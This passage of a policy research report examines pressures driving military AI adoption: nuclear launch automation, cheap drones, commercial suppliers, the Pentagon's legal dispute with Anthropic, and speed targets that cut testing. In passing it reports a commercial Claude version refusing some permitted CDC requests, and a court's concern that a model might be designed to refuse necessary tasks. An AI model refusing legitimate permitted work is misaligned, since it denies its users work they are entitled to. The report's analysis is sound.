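Only Russia is known to have built a system that moves launch authority automatically. If neither explanation were true and chance had picked one of the nine nuclear-armed states to build such a system, the probability of picking an autocracy would be one in three, since three of the nine (Russia, China and North Korea) are clearly autocracies. If North Korea's law also describes a real automated system, the probability of picking two autocracies would be 3/9 × 2/8, or about 8%. Even this generous count would not meet the usual 5% standard for ruling out coincidence.

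The explanations are also hard to separate because the states most suspected of automating are both autocratic and fearful. Nobody can observe a government's confidence in its second strike, so analysts infer it partly from what the government builds. If they cite Poseidon as evidence that Russia feels insecure, they cannot then use that insecurity to explain Poseidon. Secrecy biases the comparison further. The United States set its policy through published reviews and open votes, whereas foreigners learned of Perimeter years after engineers had designed it. An automated system in a closed state could be missing from the record because its government has hidden it.

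Other causes could also explain the Russian case. Russia inherited Perimeter from the Soviet Union and might never have built such a system itself. Poseidon has brought Putin prestige and given shipyards work. Studying one country over time would give better evidence than comparing countries again, since its regime and armed forces would stay roughly the same while its vulnerability changed. China over the next decade is the obvious case, if outsiders can learn what its warning software does.

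The table sets out the little that is public, with "none public" meaning that no automation of launch decisions has come to light.

| State | Force vulnerability | Regime type | Known automation | Declared limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | Large, varied force; fears losing its leaders | Autocracy | Perimeter; Poseidon in testing | Stresses human oversight; opposed the 2025 UN text |
| United States | Low, thanks to submarines | Democracy | Transmission of launch orders once a person starts it; AI for warning data in development | Human in the loop for informing and executing decisions |
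| China | Falling as its arsenal grows | Autocracy | None public; interest in AI decision support | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons |
| Britain and France | Small forces, mainly on submarines | Democracies | None public | Promised human control in 2022; opposed the 2025 UN text |
| India | Small force | Democracy | None public | Humans should decide on use; no first use |
| Pakistan | High: small force, short warning | Elected government, powerful army | None public | Did not oppose the 2025 UN text |
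| North Korea | High | Autocracy | Unclear; its law requires an "automatic" strike if an attack endangers command | Opposed the 2025 UN text |
| Israel | Uncertain | Democracy | None public | Does not acknowledge having nuclear weapons; opposed the 2025 UN text |

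## Money, contracts and military organisations as drivers of adoption

Fear of a disarming strike and distrust of officers may help explain why a government automates nuclear launch. They explain much less about why armed forces are buying drones, chatbots and targeting software, which they do whether or not they feel vulnerable. Budgets, directives, contracts and court records are better evidence for these purchases, because they record what officials ordered, paid for and argued about at the time. Most of the useful documents are American, since the United States publishes more than other nuclear powers and one of its AI suppliers took the government to court in 2026. Many of them refer to the Department of Defense by the administration's new name, the Department of War.

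### Cheap drones and the people who fly them

LUCAS, an American attack drone modelled on Iran's Shahed-136, costs $20,000 to $50,000, according to Newsinfo's *В США затеяли перестройку военных сил*. Mark Cancian of CSIS, quoted in the same article, notes that "drone" can mean a $500 quadcopter or a $150 million Triton, the Navy's reconnaissance aircraft. The price of one Triton would buy 3,000 to 7,500 LUCAS drones. The two do different jobs, but a planner with a fixed budget has to take the difference in price into account.

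Officials also talk about the "cost exchange", which compares what each side spends to counter the other's weapons. If a defender fires a $1 million interceptor at a $35,000 drone, the attacker gains financially even when the interceptor hits. In July 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered cheap, expendable drones for every squad by the end of 2026, arguing that adversaries together build millions a year, according to Defence Blog's *Pentagon orders rapid drone build-up*. The war in Ukraine supports the case for drones, which cause about 70% of Russian casualties according to an estimate cited in The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities*.

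Cheap drones reduce the number of soldiers needed only if each drone takes little human attention. Flying 1,000 drones takes 1,000 pilots if each drone needs its own, but only 50 if one person can run 20. In January 2026 the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit opened a competition worth up to $100 million for software that lets one operator command a mixed fleet by voice or text, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW's Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Moves Ahead*. The official in charge says this puts the operator at the centre. But an operator who needs a minute to check a target can check only 60 an hour, or three per drone in a fleet of 20. If the drones find targets faster than that, the operator has to slow the fleet down or stop checking. Militaries trying to save manpower can therefore move from piloted drones to autonomous ones without anybody deciding that machines should choose targets.

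It is harder to show that a shortage of soldiers started the process. The US Army fell about 15,000 short of its goal of 60,000 recruits in 2022, but it met its goals in 2024 and 2025, and Hegseth's main drone orders came at about the same time or later. Those orders cite enemy production and slow American procurement, not a shortage of recruits. Drone forces also need people, and the Army is expanding its career fields for robotics. Manpower probably matters more to a country like Ukraine, which is fighting a larger enemy.

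### Firms that build for civilians and sell to armies

A company that has trained a language model for office workers can offer it to a defence ministry at little extra cost, and the ministry gets something it could not easily have built. *Code, Command, and Conflict* (Mishra, Pandey and colleagues, 2025) reports that Google, Meta and OpenAI at first banned military use of their models and later lifted the bans, and that smaller states, which cannot afford to train such models, can now license them. In December 2025 the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil, a platform that offers commercial models to its 3 million personnel. *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* (Annett and Giordano, 2026) describes plans to put Grok, the model from Elon Musk's AI company, on classified and unclassified networks. A general-purpose model can thus reach staff before anyone has decided exactly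 what they should use it for.

Company leaders also advise on what the military will need. Executives from Meta, OpenAI and Palantir have joined the Army's Detachment 201. In September 2026 Hegseth chose Musk, Palmer Luckey and the former politician Newt Gingrich to lead Project Meridian, a study of future warfare, according to MeriTalk's *Hegseth Unveils Plans for Autonomous Warfare Command*. Luckey founded Anduril, which makes uncrewed combat aircraft for the Air Force. Three watchdog groups sued in November, alleging that the study broke federal rules on open meetings and balanced membership. A judge called the study "entirely opaque" and ordered the Pentagon to preserve its records, according to International Business Times UK's *Judge Calls Elon Musk and Pete Hegseth's Pentagon Panel 'Entirely Opaque'* (2026).

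This is evidence of access rather than influence, because the study's findings are not due until January 2027. MITRE, the non-profit that runs the study, says participants gain no advantage in procurement. Still, a study co-led by a maker of autonomous weapons is unlikely to conclude that the United States needs fewer of them.

Johansen and Kruck (2025), in *The competence–control trade-off in military AI innovation*, argue that a state that gives private experts a free hand gets better technology but loses control over it. Rapid technical change encourages governments to leave firms alone, while rivalry with other powers pushes them to take more control. Johansen and Kruck expect governments under strong pressure from both to keep buying from firms but impose strict rules and sanctions. Within months, the Pentagon took roughly this approach with Anthropic.

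### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the company won an agreement worth up to $200 million. Its terms allowed the Pentagon to use Claude for offensive cyber operations but not for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. That autumn the Pentagon demanded that the company permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept those two, saying that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California described these facts as undisputed in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

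On 24 February 2026 Hegseth told Anthropic that the Pentagon had many other suppliers who had never raised such concerns, and gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he would either declare it a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might expose the military to spying or sabotage, or use emergency powers to make it provide Claude without restrictions. On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing business with the company. Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws, which led to two court cases.

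| Date in 2026 | Court | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Spring | District court, California | Temporarily blocked the measures |
| 8 April | Appeals court, Washington | Refused to suspend the designation under the other law |
| 27 August | District court, California | Ruled for Anthropic on most claims, finding illegal retaliation for its public criticism |
| 25 September | Appeals court, Washington | Upheld the designation under the other law, 2–1 |

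The August and September rulings conflict less than they seem to. The majority in Washington had "no quarrel" with the California decision, according to myMotherLode's *Federal court says Pentagon can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, but held that Anthropic's motives did not matter under the law before it. The majority found it reasonable to fear that Anthropic might design Claude to refuse tasks the Pentagon considered necessary. The dissenting judge wrote that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

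The government's worry about reliability has some basis. In 2025 a commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention until Anthropic helped fix the problem. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues that a supplier of critical software creates uncertainty in operations if it reserves control over lawful uses. But the California court found that Anthropic has no access to Claude once the Pentagon has installed it and cannot enforce its usage policy by technical means. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody can fully inspect. Neither court questioned the Pentagon's right to choose another supplier, and Anthropic had offered to help it switch.

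On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the Washington case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because since 2018 the court has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive. For now, the Pentagon can remove Claude from its systems and ban it from defence work.

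The dispute is evidence against the idea that companies push AI on reluctant armed forces, because the buyer wanted more freedom than the seller would grant. A demand for "all lawful uses" removes one obstacle to building autonomous weapons with Claude, though it is not an order to build them. Other suppliers can also see what a refusal may cost. Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in business, according to Military Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Some employees of OpenAI and Google nevertheless filed a brief supporting Anthropic in a personal capacity, according to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

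The Pentagon also found it hard to do without Claude. The war on Iran began the day after Trump's order, and American forces kept using the software through Maven, according to the Washington Examiner's *Judge blocks Pentagon's punitive measures against 'supply chain risk' Anthropic*.

### Orders that reward speed

A programme manager has good reason to hurry if the department counts how quickly units adopt AI but not the errors that careful testing prevented. The Department of War (2026) took this approach in the AI strategy that Hegseth signed on 9 January. The strategy set up seven priority projects, whose leaders must demonstrate progress to senior officials every month, according to Forecast International's *The U.S. DoD's AI Acceleration Strategy* (2026). One project covers battle management and decision support.

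Hegseth also created a Barrier Removal Board that meets monthly and can waive any requirement that slows AI down, unless Congress has written it into law. Officials must now "measure and manage" adoption rates, as quoted in GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils 'Wartime Footing' for Military AI in Strategy Document*. The strategy also calls for "model parity", meaning that military users should receive the latest commercial models within 30 days of release. Courtney notes in *The AI Acquisition Nexus* that programme managers have to meet these demands while following the binding rules in the 2026 defence act. The 30-day target is a particular problem for trust because officers would have little time to learn one model's weaknesses before the next arrived.

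In May 2025 Hegseth cut the staff of the Pentagon's independent testing office from 94 to about 45, expecting to save more than $300 million a year. Congress created the office in the 1980s to oversee how the armed services test weapons in realistic conditions. The services still run their own tests, which the law requires for major weapons, but the cut left fewer people outside the services to notice when a test was too easy or never took place.

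Deadlines can lead a military programme to cut testing even without competition from an enemy. *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (Scharre, 2021) describes the V-22 Osprey, an aircraft that takes off like a helicopter. Because of schedule pressure, the programme ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow condition, which later caused a crash that killed 19 people. The programme's manager said that meeting a funding deadline had mattered more than finishing the tests.

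The planned US Autonomous Warfare Command would add to the pressure. Hegseth announced it on 30 September 2026, and a memo of 30 November sets a deadline of 1 October 2027 for it to begin operating (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). Its mission includes building cheap uncrewed forces rapidly and "winning the cost exchange". The Senate Armed Services Committee has proposed a similar command with authority over its own operational tests (The National Law Review, *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*), so an organisation created to field drones quickly would also judge whether they were ready.

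There is a serious case for buying and updating military technology quickly. Ryan, in *Project Agincourt and the New US Autonomous Warfare Command*, argues that Ukraine and Russia have modernised while fighting, and that Western forces at peace have lagged. A drone can be obsolete before a normal purchase is complete. In Ukraine, developers improve Delta, a battlefield data system, while units are using it, and updates arrive within days. But Ukrainian developers find out almost at once when an update fails, and nobody gets such feedback on warning software or on a drone meant for a war with China.

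### Service rivalries and office software

In June 2026 Hegseth put most drones, and autonomy and swarming software, under one official, according to MeriTalk's *Hegseth Creates New Pentagon Role to Oversee Military Drone Programs*. The armed services kept their largest uncrewed aircraft programmes and will probably keep most of the purchasing money. The Air Force plans at least 500 uncrewed combat aircraft by 2032. Each service will set up its own branch of the new command, according to Myers and Tucker (2026), in *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss 'generational change' of Autonomous Warfare Command*.

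Rivalry of this kind can slow adoption, because services argue over who controls what, and Cancian expects friction. It can also speed adoption, because a service that moves early has a better claim to the money, regardless of how good its weapons are. The day after Hegseth's speech, the Army issued orders for its own autonomous systems command and told units to field autonomous artillery, combat vehicles and reconnaissance systems by fiscal year 2028.

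Software also reaches operations by less formal routes. Kreps distinguishes official programmes, trials during exercises, updates made in a war zone, and "shadow" adoption, in which units use commercial tools without approval. Soldiers used civilian GPS receivers this way in the 1990s. Ukrainian troops coordinated over Telegram until their government banned it from official devices in 2024, fearing that Russia could exploit the app.

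Kreps recommends giving staff secure, approved tools so that they have less reason to use others. GenAI.mil fits that advice, but it also makes a chatbot part of ordinary work. An analyst who uses it to draft a travel request can also use it to summarise intercepted messages. The false report about a Chinese ship in 2026 began with an analyst using a chatbot, without any senior official having to decide that AI should influence a boarding operation. Adoption of this kind matters for crises because it bypasses the reviews that would apply to a new warning system.

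### What holds adoption back

Some of the military's older caution persists despite the new directives. Air Force Materiel Command, which develops and buys much of the Air Force's equipment, plans to adopt AI in four phases and must meet the criteria for each before starting the next, according to ExecutiveGov's *AFMC Issues Data Strategy & Implementation Plan*. The first phase is mostly an inventory and takes about six months. The plan also tells staff to follow the Pentagon's 2021 responsible-AI guidance, although Hegseth's January strategy dismissed some of the thinking behind such rules as "utopian idealism".

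Delays were normal with earlier technologies. Kreps notes that long tests, slow changes in doctrine and quarrels between services kept the American armed forces from using laser-guided bombs and naval computer networks widely until years after they worked. Military specifications also favour robust equipment over the newest. However, the armed forces tolerate accidents that few civilian employers would. Scharre reports that accidents caused nearly 32% of American military deaths between 2006 and 2020. A commander used to that level of risk may accept an unreliable drone, but an accident near another nuclear power's forces could kill many more people than just the drone's operators.

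Doubts about verification and liability may do little to slow adoption overall, as the Anthropic case suggests. In 2017 JASON, a group of scientists who advise the Pentagon, warned that nobody could yet verify neural networks as engineers verify other software, and asked who would answer for lethal systems that used them. At the appeals hearing in the Anthropic case, one judge called AI "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. That is an argument against relying on any language model, yet the government used it to exclude one supplier while buying from others.

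Congress may be the strongest check on the expansion. Support there for the new command looks weak, according to Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous*, and the budget bill that was supposed to pay for much of the expansion has stalled. Under the 30 November memo, Hegseth can delegate powers he already has if Congress does not pass the legislation.

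### Whether this is an arms race

Scharre argued in 2021 that there was no AI arms race. He used the political scientist Michael Wallace's definition, under which rival states' military spending must grow abnormally fast, by more than 10% a year instead of the usual 4–5%, and must do so because of the rivalry and not for domestic reasons. Scharre noted that AI research made up only about 0.7% of the American defence budget. The figures have grown since, although they do not all count the same things.

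| Estimate | Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 2020 | $5 billion | AI research and development |
| World, 2022 | $4.6 billion | Military AI |
| World, 2023 | $9.2 billion | Military AI |
| World, 2028 (forecast) | $38.8 billion | Military AI |
| United States, requested | $54.6 billion | Autonomous warfare |

One estimate of world spending on military AI in 2022 is lower than another estimate of what the United States alone spent in 2020, so either the two define AI differently or one is wrong. The apparent doubling between 2022 and 2023 may also be partly due to differences in method. The forecast for 2028 that Mishra and colleagues cite implies growth of about 33% a year from 2023. The American request would be about 3.6% of the $1.5 trillion defence budget that Trump wants, five times the 2020 share, but it includes drones as well as software, and it depended on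 the stalled bill.

Wallace's test for an arms race uses total military spending, and by that measure the answer has become less clear. Trump's proposed budget of $1.5 trillion would be about 50% more than the year before. China's official defence budget has grown by about 7% a year, which is above normal but below Wallace's threshold. If Congress approved Trump's budget, US spending would be growing at arms-race speed while China's would not. Scharre's conclusion therefore still holds on the published figures, but it depends on a vote in Congress and on Chinese figures that outsiders cannot check and doubt are complete.

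Domestic pressures from contracts, careers and competition between the services push military spending up even without a foreign rival. American officials nearly always cite foreign production to justify new programmes. Some of their fear is surely real, but the argument also helps them win funding, and documents written to persuade Congress cannot show which motive matters more.

Comparable Chinese documents are scarce. Grantland and colleagues describe an autonomous combat vehicle that a state-owned arms company unveiled in 2025, which runs on a model from the Chinese firm DeepSeek, and military engineers training AI to coordinate swarms of drones and ground robots. None of these systems has been used in combat. American export controls have forced Chinese defence firms to use older chips. Mishra and colleagues write that Chinese law compels companies to cooperate with state security bodies.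 A Chinese firm that wanted limits like Anthropic's would probably have no public way to insist on them, so the commercial pressure may be just as strong but leave no court record. Announcements of successful prototypes are weak evidence too, because the engineers who make the announcements also need funding.

Scharre's main concern applied whether or not the competition was called an arms race. Even when states spend little, they can be caught in a security dilemma, in which steps that make one state safer make another less safe. Robert Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, asked how the United States should respond if a rival's machines made faster decisions, "even if they're bad". If each side automates to keep up with the other, both can end up with less control over a war and no advantage. The race models raise a similar worry about safety, and the V-22 aircraft shows that a military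 can neglect testing even without a rival.

### Which of the six uses the pressures reach

Most of these pressures encourage using more AI of some kind, and they are stronger for some of the six uses that most directly affect crisis stability than for others.

| Use | Pressure to adopt | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Automated nuclear launch | Hardly any in American budgets or contracts | Stated policy and leaders' wish for control |
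| Early warning | Modernisation of old systems | Lack of real attack data; testing |
| Tracking and targeting nuclear forces | Indirect, through general targeting software | Limits of sensors |
| Decision support | Strong: commercial supply, speed targets, office use | Users' distrust; suppliers' errors |
| Autonomous conventional weapons | Strong: unit cost, operator shortages, the new command | Congress, reliability and service disputes |
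| Cyber attack and fabrication | Commercial models that can already do much of the work | Target defences and suppliers' limits |

The Pentagon wants to turn intelligence into strikes faster. Software bought to find conventional missile launchers will also find nuclear ones if they look alike, as with China's DF-26, which can carry either type of warhead. This pressure on targeting software is easy to miss because nobody has to ask for a nuclear version.

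Underwater drones raise a similar problem, because an opponent may be unable to tell which submarines the drones are hunting. Hegseth's June memo gives the new drone manager authority over uncrewed underwater vessels, in coordination with the official who manages submarine programmes. The Navy could buy more of these drones because they are cheap, without anyone deciding to threaten China's missile submarines.
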